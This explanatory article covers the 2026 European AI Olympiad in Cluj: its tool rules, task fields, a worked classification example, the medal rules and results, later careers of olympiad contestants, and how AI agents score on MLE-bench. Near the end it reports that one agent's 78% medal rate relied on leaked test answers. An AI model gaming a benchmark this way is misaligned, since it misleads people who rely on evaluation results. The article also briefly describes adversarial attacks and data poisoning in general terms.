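Reports from Cluj cover the timetable much better than the rules on tools. The rules below are from the 2025 IOAI in Beijing, because the Cluj contest's format was closer to the IOAI's than to the IAIO's. The Cluj organisers may have departed from any of them.

| Subject | IOAI rule, Beijing 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computers | Identical laptops, and a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory for each contestant |
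| Internet | Six reference sites on programming and AI, plus a translation site |
| Pretrained models | Those included in the installed libraries, no downloads |
| AI assistants | GPT-4o-mini only, with at most 4,000 tokens per query |
| Software | PyTorch, scikit-learn and other common Python libraries, but not TensorFlow or Keras |
| Own material | No books, phones, calculators or storage devices |
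| When time is up | No further training |

A pretrained model is one that someone else has already trained, usually on a very large dataset. A common example is ResNet, an image-recognition network, which contestants in Beijing could use because it came with one of the libraries. They could also look things up on Hugging Face, one of the six permitted sites, where people share thousands of pretrained models, but they could not download a model from it. Without that rule, the contest would partly have tested who knew the best model to download.

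In May 2025, the IOAI's scientific committee promised contestants ChatGPT 4o for improving their code and finding bugs (*Second version of the Contest Rules is here*, 2025), but by August the rules gave them GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model. A token is a word or part of a word, so 4,000 tokens come to roughly 3,000 words of English, which is plenty for a function and its error message.

Giving everyone the same weak assistant makes sense. It saves a student from losing twenty minutes to a misplaced bracket, and it helps those who understand a method but cannot remember the name of a command. A strong assistant would write most of the solution, so the contest would rank students by how well they delegate. Because assistants keep improving, organisers who want to avoid this have to keep using an old model or ban assistants.

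Emil Burloi, who won Romania's gold medal in Cluj, told Mărăcine that it is intelligent to use AI to understand something better or for inspiration, but not to let it think in your place. That is good advice for homework, but contest organisers need a simpler rule because they can't check whether a student used a chatbot to understand or to avoid thinking. In Beijing, organisers monitored and recorded every contestant's screen. Cluj also had unofficial contestants who took part online, and they would have been much harder to supervise.

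The IOAI still regulated the same things for Astana in 2026. Its technical appendix had sections on libraries, language models, hardware and pretrained models, allowed websites and evaluation limits. Some of the 2026 limits appear in the rules for a separate track in which AI models, rather than students, attempted the tasks (IOAI, 2026). Each entry could make 50 submissions per problem, and each submission was supposed to run in under 30 minutes. The IOAI described the submission environment as "analogous to that of the main competition", so the students' limits may have been similar.

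### Do contestants "create ChatGPT"?

Bogdan Miron, who said that the students do not use ChatGPT but create it, also told Cornea that they produce their models "from zero".

The part about creating ChatGPT is wrong by a factor of more than 100,000. A good graphics processor performs around 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ in five hours. Training GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of the first ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take about a century on the student's processor.

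"From zero" is closer to the truth but probably not literal either. In a release carried by Agerpres, the organisers similarly claim that contestants design, train and optimise their own models rather than use existing models or ready-made solutions. But much of modern AI work is *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on new data. With only a few thousand images, a fine-tuned ResNet will usually beat a network that starts from random values, because the ResNet can already recognise edges and shapes. The 2026 syllabus of IOAI (2025) includes fine-tuning, pretrained networks for images and text, and ready-made language models.

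Some olympiad tasks require students to work with an existing model and understand very well how it works, without creating one themselves. Before the first IOAI in 2024, students got a small version of SDXL, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. They had to make it draw a zebra when asked for a giraffe, and vice versa, by changing values inside the network rather than the request. At the contest itself, they had to make the same model add a fire hydrant to any picture of a cow while keeping the cow. Both tasks are in *awesome ioai tasks*.

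The interpretability and security tasks in Cluj may have been similar, since both subjects are about how a trained model behaves. Contestants train, adapt or examine small models, each for a single task, which is a more accurate description than Miron's remark.

### The five fields

The ministry named five fields for the six tasks, so either two tasks came from the same field or the list was incomplete. Nitro keeps past contests on its platform for practice, so future contestants should be able to try the Cluj tasks. Press coverage gives only the fields, but published tasks from other olympiads show what each field can involve.

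In an *interpretability* task, students work out why a model gives the answers it does. Suppose a model tells sweet chestnuts from horse chestnuts almost perfectly, but only because someone photographed all the sweet ones on a wooden table. To discover this, a student can cover a small square of a photograph with grey, run the model again and note how far its confidence falls, then repeat this across the whole picture. If covering the nut changes little and covering the table changes a lot, the model is relying on the table. Organisers can mark such a task objectively if they planted the flaw themselves. One national contest in *awesome ioai tasks* had students generate explanations for credit scores.

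In a full *optical character recognition* (OCR) task, the program must find the lines of writing, separate the characters and identify each one. A common metric is the character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to change, add or delete to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. A program that reads "CLUJ" as "CIUJ" has one error in four characters, or 25%. Organisers can also provide characters that are already separated, so that the program only has to identify them.

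Romania's national round in May 2025 had a task close to OCR, in which students classified Byzantine musical notation. Singers in Orthodox churches use these signs, which mostly show how far the melody rises or falls from the previous note. The subject was a clever choice because ordinary text-reading software would not have helped and probably few students knew the signs, so they had to learn them from the data.

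In *mathematical and physical modelling*, the student has to recover a rule from measurements. A task in *awesome ioai tasks* asks for the motion of a pendulum when some of the data points are missing. A neural network could learn the curve from the remaining points but may go badly wrong in a long gap. A student who remembers some physics can instead write the angle at time *t* as

θ(t) = A · e^(−bt) · cos(ωt + φ)

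where A is the size of the first swing, b is how quickly friction dampens it, ω is its speed and φ is its starting position. The computer then has to find only four values, and the formula fills the gaps by itself as long as the swings are small. Weather forecasting, which Cornea mentioned before the contest as an example of a task, also belongs in this field, but there nobody can write the answer in one line.

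*Computer vision* covers most other work with images. The model may have to name what is in a picture, draw a box around each object or mark every pixel that belongs to it. Published tasks include detecting and counting coins and, in Kazakhstan's team selection, restoring images distorted by a filter. Cornea's example of looking for cancer on X-rays would also fit here, though accuracy would be a poor metric for rare tumours, as it is for rare horse chestnuts.

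The *security of machine learning* covers deliberate attempts to make a model fail. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person notices nothing but the model's answer changes, or slip wrong examples into the training data. A task can ask students either to find changes that fool a given model or to train a model that still works on altered images, scored by its accuracy on them. One published task asks students to produce AI-generated text that gets past a detector. In the Romanian national round of 2025, students instead built a detector to tell human from AI text.

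The Cluj contest went beyond the 2026 IOAI syllabus by setting tasks on interpretability and security. The syllabus lists neither subject, and it excludes every topic it does not list. A student could have attempted these tasks with methods from the syllabus, but someone who had prepared only for the IOAI might never have practised either subject.

### A worked example: letters on library cards

The following task and all its results are invented. A library wants to digitise its old handwritten catalogue cards. The organisers have cut the cards into small pictures of one lower-case letter each, and the model has to classify each picture as one of the 31 letters of the Romanian alphabet.

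The contestant gets 6,000 letters with the right answers, 100 from each of 60 cards. The contestant also gets 1,500 test letters from other cards, without answers. The platform uses 300 of these, picked at random, for the leaderboard that contestants see during the contest. The other 1,200 decide the final score, and the contestant does not know which are which.

The metric is accuracy. The organisers' own simple solution gets 60%, so an accuracy of 60% or less earns nothing. An accuracy of 95% or more earns 100 points, and in between the points rise evenly. A model that gets 81% of the letters right therefore earns

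(81 − 60) / (95 − 60) × 100 = 60 points.

Each additional percentage point of accuracy is worth about 2.9 contest points.

**Looking at the data.** A sensible student first spends five minutes looking at the pictures and sees that each card has its own handwriting and ink, some cards are crooked, and some letters have faded. The test letters come from cards that are not in the training data, so the validation letters should too. The student therefore sets aside 12 whole cards, with 1,200 letters, for validation and trains on the other 48.

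**A simple baseline.** The student shrinks every picture to 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 brightness values, and uses logistic regression. This method gives each pixel a weight for each letter, adds up the weighted values and picks the letter with the highest total. Learning the roughly 24,000 weights takes under a minute. The method gets 61% on the validation cards, which is worth 3 points. The student uploads the predictions anyway, to find any mistake in the file format before the last five minutes.

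A convolutional network works better than logistic regression, which ties each weight to a fixed pixel and so fails when a letter sits slightly to the left of its usual position. The network avoids this by sliding the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Its first layer might find strokes and curves, and later layers combine them into letters. A small convolutional network trains in four minutes and gets 74%, or 40 points.

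**Error analysis.** The student next looks at the mistakes, which is usually better than going straight to a bigger network. An accuracy of 74% on 1,200 letters means 312 errors. About a hundred of them are confusions between letters such as *s* and *ș* or *t* and *ț*, which differ only by a small comma underneath. At 28 by 28 pixels the comma has almost disappeared, so a bigger network would not have helped with these. The student goes back to the original images, shrinks them only to 56 by 56 pixels, and trains again. The errors fall to 264, for an accuracy of 78%.

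Many of the remaining errors come from crooked cards. The student now has the program rotate each training picture by a new random angle of up to ten degrees every time it is used, so that the network learns to recognize crooked letters. The IOAI syllabus gives flipping, cropping and added noise as basic examples of this technique, called data augmentation, but flipping would be a bad idea here because a mirrored *b* looks like a *d*. With the rotations, the network makes 228 errors and reaches 81%.

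| Model | Training time | Errors on 1,200 letters | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 28 × 28 pixels | under 1 minute | 468 | 61% | 3 |
| Small convolutional network, 28 × 28 pixels | 4 minutes | 312 | 74% | 40 |
| Same network, 56 × 56 pixels | 9 minutes | 264 | 78% | 51 |
| Same, with random rotations | 12 minutes | 228 | 81% | 60 |

**Final submission.** After about 80 minutes, the student could fine-tune a pretrained network and perhaps gain another 10 points, but the other two tasks are still at zero, and the first 40 points of a task usually take much less work than the last 40. So the student retrains the same network on all 60 cards, uploads the predictions and opens the next task. If the final accuracy on the 1,200 hidden letters is also 81%, the score is 60.

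The same model would score higher under the IOAI's 2025 formula, which set the threshold for full marks at the best contestant's result or 90% of the result of the scientific committee's own solution, whichever was higher. If the committee's solution had reached 95% on the library cards, the second figure would be 85.5%. The student's 81% would then get 70 points if the best contestant got 90% of the letters right, and 82 points if nobody got more than 85.5%.

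The IOAI's method still works if the committee has somewhat underestimated a task's difficulty, because the best contestant needs only 90% of the committee's result to get full marks. But one brilliant solution lowers everyone else's points on that task, so the task counts for less in their totals. Setting the scale beforehand, as the Romanian organisers did for their 2025 national olympiad, avoids this but requires a good guess about what students can do in five hours.

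### How it goes wrong

The easiest mistake in the library task is to split the data at random. If the student sets aside 1,200 letters from the whole pile instead of 12 whole cards, nearly every card has letters in both the training and validation sets. The student then validates the network on handwriting it learned during training, a problem researchers call leakage. The student might see an accuracy of 88% and expect 80 points but get 51, because the network's accuracy on unfamiliar handwriting is only 78%. Leakage also leads to bad decisions later, since the student will keep changes that help the network memorise handwriting and reject some that would have helped it read new cards.

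The test data can also leak into training. Anyone who knows the alphabet can read most of the test letters, type in the answers and add these letters to the training set, so that the network learns from the same examples used to score it. A student could even skip the network and label all 1,500 letters by hand, which would take 50 minutes at two seconds per letter and would probably earn close to full marks. Organisers can forbid hand labelling, but a better defence is to ask for the code and run it on pictures that the contestants have never received. The risk of hand labelling is one reason to prefer tasks that require more than a file of predictions.

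A more ambitious student may choose a model that is too slow. Suppose 90 minutes remain and the student wants to fine-tune a large network that needs 20 passes through the data. A test on 600 letters takes one minute, so a pass through all 6,000 would take about ten minutes and the whole training about 200. After running this test, the student would choose a smaller network or fewer passes. Without it, the student would still be training the network when the contest ended, and the IOAI's 2025 rules allowed no extra time for training. Saving the network after every pass would at least leave something to submit. Slowness can also matter after the upload if the platform runs the contestant's code, as with the 30-minute target for AI models in Astana.

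The most tempting mistake is to tune the model to the visible leaderboard. It covers only 300 letters, and a different 300 would have given a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For an accuracy of 81% it is

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 300) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points. On this task's scale, that is about 6 contest points. A change that raises the leaderboard score from 60 to 64 may therefore have done nothing for the model.

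Repeated submissions make it worse. Suppose a student uploads 20 versions of the network that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 81%. If their leaderboard results varied independently, the best result would be about 85% on average, purely by luck. The student would pick that version, expect 72 points and get about 60. In practice the effect is smaller because similar networks make many of the same mistakes, but the leaderboard score of the chosen version is still too high on average.

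A careful student uses the leaderboard to check the validation result. There are 1,200 validation letters, four times as many as on the leaderboard, so the standard error is half as large, about 1.1 percentage points if the letters are independent. Letters from the same card are not quite independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Chance can explain a validation score of 81% and a leaderboard score of 83%, but a drop from 88% to 78% is far too large for luck, and the student should check how they split the cards.

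## How medals were awarded and who won

After the second contest day, each student in Cluj had a total between 0 and 600 points, and medals depended on how those totals ranked. Half of the official contestants receive a medal, with two silvers and three bronzes for every gold. Similar olympiads in informatics and mathematics do the same, according to RKB. Contestants from guest delegations are not official contestants, and presumably neither are the students who took part unofficially online.

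### From points to medals

The ratio 1:2:3 splits the medals into six equal parts, one of which is gold. Since only half of the contestants get a medal, gold goes to one sixth of one half, or the top twelfth. Silver goes to the next sixth of the field and bronze to the next quarter. With 84 official contestants, there would be 42 medals:

| Medal | Share of contestants | Number | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
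| Gold | 1/12 | 7 | 1 to 7 |
| Silver | 1/6 | 14 | 8 to 21 |
| Bronze | 1/4 | 21 | 22 to 42 |
| None | 1/2 | 42 | 43 to 84 |

The 84 is only an example, chosen because it divides evenly by twelve, but the real number of official contestants was probably close. If uoi.ua's count of 94 contestants includes the eight Romanians, who ended up as guests, there were at most 86 official contestants, and fewer if the 94 also includes other guests or online contestants.

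RKB does not explain what happens when the numbers do not divide evenly or when students tie. EUROAI took much else from CEOI, so it may have adopted CEOI's rules for these cases too. CEOI's current regulations set the gold cut-off at the highest score that gives gold to at least a twelfth of the contestants. The silver cut-off is the highest score that gives at least a quarter of them gold or silver, and the bronze cut-off is the highest score that gives at least half of them a medal.

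The words "at least" mean fractions round up. A twelfth of 86 is a little over 7, so 86 contestants would get 8 golds. They would also get 14 silvers and 21 bronzes, for 43 medals in total.

Students who tie at a cut-off all get the better medal. Suppose the sixth-best of the 84 students has 290 points and the next two have 282 each. A cut-off of 290 would give too few golds, so it drops to 282 and eight students get gold. The extra gold reduces the number of silvers to 13, because the silver cut-off depends on the combined number of golds and silvers. The total stays at 42 medals, since only a tie at the bronze cut-off can increase it.

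CEOI used to be less strict. Its 2024 regulations aimed to give medals to "about 50%" of contestants, with a gold-silver-bronze ratio of "approximately 1:2:3", and the team leaders voted on the minimum scores. They could therefore put a cut-off in a natural gap between scores, so that a student didn't miss a gold by one point. The exact formula doesn't allow this, but it is harder to argue about, which probably makes it the better choice for a first-year olympiad whose delegations have never worked together.

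### How olympiads treat guests

At CEOI, guests and the host country's second team compete for the same medals as everyone else, and the organisers count them when calculating how many medals to award. A strong guest can therefore push a student from a member country down to a lower medal or out of the medals.

The European Junior Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for younger students, avoids this. Under its rules, guests receive medals, and their certificates state that the achievement is equivalent to that medal level, but guests do not affect how many medals go to the eligible countries. The organisers can work out the cut-offs without the guests and then give each guest the medal that matches their score.

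EUROAI seems closer to the junior olympiad on this point. RKB's rule refers to half of the *official* contestants, and the organisers removed a guest delegation from the official ranking but still credited its students with medals.

### Who won

Roman Mielamud of Ukraine won with 323 points, and Mielamud's teammate Rostyslav Yabchenko also took gold. Both came from schools in Kyiv (Твоє місто, *Київські школярі здобули два «золота» на першій Європейській олімпіаді зі штучного інтелекту*, 2026). uoi.ua lists the other two Ukrainians, Andrii Tatarinov and Vladyslav Dakhno, without medals.

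North Macedonia won three bronze medals, according to МКД.МК's *Три бронзени медали за Македонија на Европската олимпијада по вештачка интелигенција* (2026). They went to Blagoj Rujanoski Stojanovski from Prilep, Andrej Angelov from Makedonska Kamenica and Todor Pljakov from Veles. The country's association of informaticians had prepared the three contestants.

Slovakia won one bronze, as Teraz.sk's *Stredoškoláci zo Slovenska uspeli na olympiádach v umelej inteligencii* (2026) confirms. The Czechs won no medals, according to RKB.

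| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2 | 0 | 0 | Official |
| North Macedonia | 0 | 0 | 3 | Official |
| Slovakia | 0 | 0 | 1 | Official |
| Czechia | 0 | 0 | 0 | Official |
| Romania | 1 | 7 | 0 | Guest |

If there were about 42 official medals, the table lists only six of them and none of the official silvers. These reports also do not name the winners of five or six official golds. Each country's press mostly covered its own students. RKB links to the contest's results page, where readers can look for the other medallists and the cut-offs.

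Ukraine came second in the team ranking, according to uoi.ua, but the federation doesn't name the winner or explain how the ranking works. If it counts golds first, as Olympic medal tables usually do, the leading team must have won at least two, which rules out Romania. If it adds up team members' points, Romania could have been first. A ranking by golds seems more likely, since two of the four Ukrainians won no medal and would have pulled down a points total.

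The Ukrainian federation published its report on 18 July, a day before the event ended, and the organisers adjusted the original official ranking at some point. If Romania was the team ahead of Ukraine, Ukraine may now officially be first.

### What a winning score of 54% means

Mielamud scored 323 points, 54% of the maximum. Artur Smoleński of Poland won the 2026 CEOI with 535 points, according to Polish Radio's *Polish teen wins Central European programming competition* (2026). If CEOI's six tasks were also worth 100 points each, he scored 89% of the maximum. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the AI tasks were much harder.

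Percentage scores at CEOI and in AI tasks measure different things. A correct and fast program gets full marks at CEOI, and strong students manage this regularly. In an AI task, full marks depend on where the organisers set the top of the scale.

In the invented library task, a model that reads 79% of the letters correctly earns 54 points. If full marks required only 85% accuracy instead of 95%, the same model would earn 76 points. So a score of 54% does not mean the winner's models were right 54% of the time.

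The total also doesn't show how the points were spread across the tasks. Mielamud could have earned about 54 points on every task, which would suggest that all the tasks were demanding but approachable. Full marks on three tasks and 23 points on the other three combined would give about the same total, but would suggest that three tasks were too hard or that even the best student ran out of time. The scores for each task are needed to tell which explanation is more likely.

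A winning score is also a poor guide to how the other contestants did, since the median score might have been 200 points or 40. The bronze cut-off would be much better because it is roughly the median.

However, the tasks were not too easy, since the winner scored 323 out of 600 points. When several students reach the maximum, the organisers cannot tell who is best, and a student can miss a gold medal through one careless slip. The scores in Cluj left plenty of room to separate the strongest students. The winner's low score also did not reduce the number of medals, because half of the official contestants would have received one whatever the winner scored.

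### Romania's eight medals

All eight Romanian students won a medal, according to the organisers' release carried by Agerpres. Emil-Andrei Burloi, from a Bucharest informatics school, won gold. The silvers went to Andrei Ciortea-Suciu, Tudor Morariu, Radu Ilie-Goga, Darius-Adrian Dobre, Mihnea-Petru Apostol, Iulian Nistor and Ștefan-Alexandru Asandei.

Burloi came third in the overall ranking but did not keep that place in the official one. The organisers write that the ranking was later adjusted under the contest's rules, after the education ministry decided that Romania would take part as a guest delegation.

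This is strange, because the ministry co-organised the contest and the IOAI's invitation offered guest places to countries outside Europe. The size of the Romanian group does not require guest status under the CEOI model either, since CEOI counts a host's second team for medals.

The organisers give no reason for the decision in that passage, and there is no sign of a public explanation from the ministry or of a dispute with other delegations.

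The date of the decision is also unclear. The release is dated 20 July, the day after the event ended, so the ministry had presumably decided by then. The adjustment came after the original ranking, but the decision may have come earlier. The Romanian wording, that the delegation should "take part" as a guest, would fit a decision made before or during the contest that the organisers had not yet applied to the ranking. It would also fit a decision made once the results were known. The difference matters to the other delegations because a country that changes its status after seeing the results also changes other students' places.

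### What the adjustment changed

Mielamud came first in both rankings. Removing the Romanians from the list moved everyone below Burloi up at least one place, so the student who was fourth overall became third, unless that student was also a guest. An official contestant who finished behind all eight Romanians moved up eight places.

The organisers may have left the Romanian guests out of the medal count from the start, in which case the adjustment changed only places. If they instead included them at first and then recalculated the medals, some students gained a medal or a better one.

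Suppose there were 92 contestants, made up of the 84 official contestants from the earlier example and the eight Romanians, and that the Romanians earned one gold and seven silvers in the joint ranking. Under CEOI's formula, the medals would be:

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania counted: Romanian students | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Romania counted: other students | 7 | 8 | 23 | 38 |
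| Romania left out: other students | 7 | 14 | 21 | 42 |

Leaving Romania out would turn six bronzes into silvers and give bronzes to four students who had no medal, and nobody would lose anything. If the Romanians also received equivalent medals, as guests do at the junior informatics olympiad, the organisers would need 50 medals instead of 46.

Guest status can even help the guests. In this example, the joint ranking has 23 golds and silvers, so a Romanian in 25th place would get a bronze. If the 24 contestants ahead included the other seven Romanians, only 17 of them would be official. As a guest, the student would then get a silver for beating the silver cut-off, which is the score of the 21st official contestant. The number of Romanian silvers, seven, may therefore depend slightly on which cut-offs the organisers used.

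Romanian reports generally give the medals in their simplest form. Dumitrescu's headline of 24 July gave Romania one gold and seven silvers. Mărăcine's headline in November still described Burloi as the student who won Romania's only gold at the European AI olympiad. Neither headline mentions the guest status.

"Romania won eight medals" fairly describes the students' results, since all eight scored at silver level or better and Burloi beat all but two contestants. But it is misleading as a description of the official medal table, which excludes guest delegations. The total is also a poor basis for comparing countries, because no other country could have won eight medals with a single team of four.

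Three weeks later, Romania's team also won eight medals at the IOAI in Astana: three golds, two silvers and three bronzes, as Dumitrescu reported. An article that credits Romania with eight medals at "the AI olympiad" in the summer of 2026 could therefore refer to either contest. The quickest way to tell which is to check the number of golds.

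## What the results say about students and countries

In its opening-day press release, carried by Agerpres, Babeș-Bolyai University linked the new AI olympiads to the need to train a new generation of researchers and engineers. The Cluj medallists have barely left school, so it is too early to know whether they will take up such work, but economists have traced what became of students from the older olympiads.

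### Mathematicians who competed as teenagers

The most useful study covers the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced what all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 had achieved in mathematics by 2015. They looked up doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a list compiled by volunteers, and publications and citations in MathSciNet, an American Mathematical Society database. Because they started from the contestants, their sample includes people who never did any research, unlike anecdotes about famous medallists.

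About 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and high scorers did so more often. The maximum score at the IMO is 42 and the average in the sample was 16. Among students from the same country, and after adjusting for the year of the contest, each extra point went with:

- a chance of a doctorate that was 1 percentage point higher
- 2.6% more publications
- 4.3% more citations

Students who scored ten points more were therefore about 10 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, which is a large difference when the average is 22%. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

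Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who had earned doctorates with other mathematicians. They calculate that an IMO gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about nine of the contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal.

The medal itself seems to have little effect on whether a student goes into research. Agarwal and Gaule compared students just above a medal threshold with students just below it, who were almost equally good, and found that the higher medal did not make a doctorate more likely. If the same is true of AI, the adjusted ranking in Cluj hardly affects a student's future in research, even if it turned a bronze into a silver.

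### Equal scores, unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries scored slightly higher at the IMO than those from rich countries, but at the same score they were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The gap in publications was 19% for lower-middle-income countries and 8% for upper-middle-income countries.

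These percentages are slightly too large, because Agarwal and Gaule read them directly off a logarithmic scale. An exact conversion turns the 34% into about 29%. The gap is still wide, and it is wider for poorer countries.

The reason is uncertain. Students in poorer countries may care less about mathematics itself and use the contest to get into a good university. They may train harder for it, so that their scores overstate their ability. Or they may be just as able but have worse universities and less money. In an article for the IMF (2025), Agarwal suggests that the reason is "perhaps" a lack of access to top universities, support and international networks. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign in the employment data that the missing mathematicians had moved to other academic subjects or to visible jobs in industry, which makes that more comforting explanation less likely.

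The study also underestimates the waste of talent, because it includes only students who reached the IMO. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of contestants and 64% of gold medallists. The lack of a medal is poor evidence that a student lacks talent, especially where [training is hard to get](#), although winning one may be good evidence of talent.

### From mathematics to AI

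It is unclear whether a medal from Cluj will predict anything, because the older olympiads differ so much from each other. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) compared five of them in *Finding Young Einsteins*. They checked which of the 100 best scorers in each olympiad in 2000 earned a doctorate in any subject, and counted the major science prizes former contestants won between 2010 and 2023.

| Olympiad | Top scorers with a doctorate | Major prizes won by former contestants |
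|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65% | about 87 |
| Physics | 66% | 9 |
| Chemistry | 66% | 1 |
| Biology | 48% | 0 |
| Informatics | 46% | 10 |

The best students in chemistry olympiads became scientists as often as those in mathematics olympiads, but they went on to win almost no prizes. So an olympiad can pick out future researchers without picking out the exceptional ones.

Informatics is the olympiad subject closest to AI. Fewer than half of its top scorers earned a doctorate, but its gold medallists were still about 17 times as likely to win a major prize as graduates of the world's ten leading universities, compared with 70 times for IMO gold medallists. The informatics estimate is rough because it is based on ten prizes in total.

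The estimates also depend on the choice of prizes. In the 2024 version of the paper, olympiad medallists accounted for 5% of the prize winners. In the abstract of a later version, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang's *Finding Young Einsteins* (2025), they account for 10% of the winners of "the world's most prestigious science prizes", and the success rate of IMO gold medallists rises from about 2% to 3%. Both versions show the same direction, but the medallists' share doubled between them, so the estimate is not precise.

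There are good reasons to expect a weaker link for EUROAI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that mathematics contests may predict so well because they draw on so many students. Brazil's contest for public schools has about 18 million participants, who need only pen and paper. The Romanian contest that selected the Cluj team had 534 registrations, so its winners may be brilliant, but they came from a much smaller part of the population.

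Doctorates and science prizes are also a poor measure of success in AI, where companies do much of the important research. Agarwal and colleagues name Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman as former olympiad contestants on OpenAI's founding team. A study that counted only academic careers could miss people like them.

It will take years to test whether a EUROAI medal predicts a career in research. Of the IMO contestants who earned a doctorate in mathematics, 90% had it within 13 years of their last contest, which for the students of July 2026 would be by 2039. Until then, the best guess is that a EUROAI medal resembles one in informatics. It is probably some indication of a student's future in research, but a weaker one than an IMO medal.

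### What Romania's medals say about Romania

Before the Cluj olympiad, Romanian students had won 27 medals at the IOAI and the IAIO: 2 gold, 10 silver and 15 bronze. In its release, the university says these medals confirm the high level of training in Romania.

Romania's record improved greatly in Astana, where its team won eight medals and finished fourth among 108 countries and territories. Three of the medals were gold, more golds than Romania had won in the previous two years combined. This brought its total at the two worldwide olympiads to 35 medals, five of them gold.

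The results from the two summer contests also show that Romania has some depth. Only two students, Darius-Adrian Dobre and Iulian Nistor, were in both the Cluj and the Astana teams, so Romania's 16 medals that summer, including the eight its guest delegation won in Cluj, went to 14 different students. One exceptional group of friends at one school could not explain that. The three gold medallists in Astana came from schools in Timișoara, Constanța and Zalău, none of which is a specialised informatics school, according to the list in Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

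But a strong team does not mean that a country is strong in AI. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* that Romania finished ahead of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany. That does not show that Romania has more advanced AI research than all of them, because the ranking compares at most eight teenagers per country. A country of about 19 million people can find eight excellent teenagers whatever its laboratories are like.

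Stanciuc gives a bleak account of those laboratories. Romania spends well under 1% of its GDP on research and development, among the lowest shares in the EU, where the average is above 2%. The European Commission has also criticised the population's low level of basic digital skills. Low average skills are consistent with the medals, because an olympiad measures only the very best students.

National policy has not gone well either. Romania has an AI strategy for 2024 to 2027, but the state quietly shelved ION, an "AI adviser" to the government, after the government that launched it left office. In August the country also risked losing a proposed AI factory worth up to €8 billion because investors had no stable government to negotiate with.

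Stanciuc goes too far in concluding that the students won "on talent alone" and that the state had little to do with it. Bursa reports that the education ministry supported the Astana team, together with the union of computer science teachers and HRIA, the national AI research project. The team's two coaches were Robert Mihai Colca, a doctoral student at the West University of Timișoara, and Mihai Nan, who teaches at Politehnica in Bucharest. Both work at public universities, so the state pays the people who trained the eight students, even though it spends little on research.

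Schools deserve less of the credit. Rector David may have supported AI lessons as a minister, but Emil Burloi, the Romanian gold medallist in Cluj, started without them. In an interview with the news site HotNews, reprinted in part in Vremea Nouă's *În loc să ne temem de AI* (2026), he says that at first he learned everything on his own, from online tutorials and articles. He got more structured training only after qualifying for the national squad. He adds that many contestants at the international AI olympiads began the same way.

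The medals are good evidence that Romania can find self-taught students and coach them well, but they are weak evidence about its schools as a whole and even weaker evidence about its research.

### Medallists who leave

The olympiad results may be a better sign of Romania's future than its past research spending is, if these 14 students build companies and laboratories there. They would have to stay, and Stanciuc cites the Commission's finding that Romania trains many ICT graduates but has persistent trouble keeping them. She doesn't say how many leave, and a figure for all ICT graduates would not show what medallists do, since medallists get far more offers from abroad than most graduates.

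Research on the IMO gives some reason for concern that a country may lose more of its best students as its results improve. Lee (2025), in *From Medals to Momentum*, found that after a country's results improved, its later contestants were more likely to win medals, but also more likely to study abroad and to attend one of the world's top 100 universities.

Leaving may well be the right decision for the students. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that IMO medallists are more productive when they move to the United States, and that a lack of money keeps many from studying where they would like to. Science as a whole probably gains when a talented Romanian goes to a better-equipped laboratory, but Romania gains only if that person returns, works with people at home or invests there. Where the 2026 team is working in 2036 would be a better measure of Romania's strength than its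 place in Astana.

### What AI agents can do in such contests

The contest is also based on the assumption that training a model by hand is a skill worth testing. This is harder to defend than it was a few years ago, because AI *agents*, language models that can write and run programs on their own, can now do most of what a contestant does.

The IOAI's track for AI models in Astana is the most direct test of this, since it used olympiad tasks. The nearest large set of published results is for MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's result with the original contestants' results and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with fewer than 100 teams, gold requires a place in the top 10%, which is close to the top twelfth at EUROAI.

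Many of the contests would look familiar to a student from Cluj. They include identifying leaves from photographs, cleaning up images of dirty documents and detecting cancer in tissue samples. The standard computer has a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, the minimum that contestants had at the 2025 IOAI.

In October 2024, the best agent on the MLE-bench leaderboard won a medal in 17% of its attempts. By February 2026, an agent called MLEvolve reached 61%, running for 12 hours instead of the standard 24. Another agent reached 78%, but its makers declared that it had used leaked test answers.

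Newer agents have done better. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many agents run experiments in parallel and pass on what they learn to the next round. The system won medals in 60 of the 75 contests, 49 of them gold. In the same comparison, Claude Code, a general programming agent, won 55 medals with the model Claude Opus 4.8, 34 of them gold. Running Praxist on all 75 contests cost US$3,054, or about $41 per contest.

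| System | Tasks | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview (Chan and colleagues) | 75 Kaggle contests | Medals in 17% | October 2024, 24 hours per contest |
| MLEvolve (Chan and colleagues) | Same | Medals in 61% | February 2026, 12 hours per contest |
| Claude Code (Li and colleagues) | Same | Medals in 73%, gold in 45% | About $512 per contest |
| Praxist (Li and colleagues) | Same | Medals in 80%, gold in 65% | About $41 per contest |

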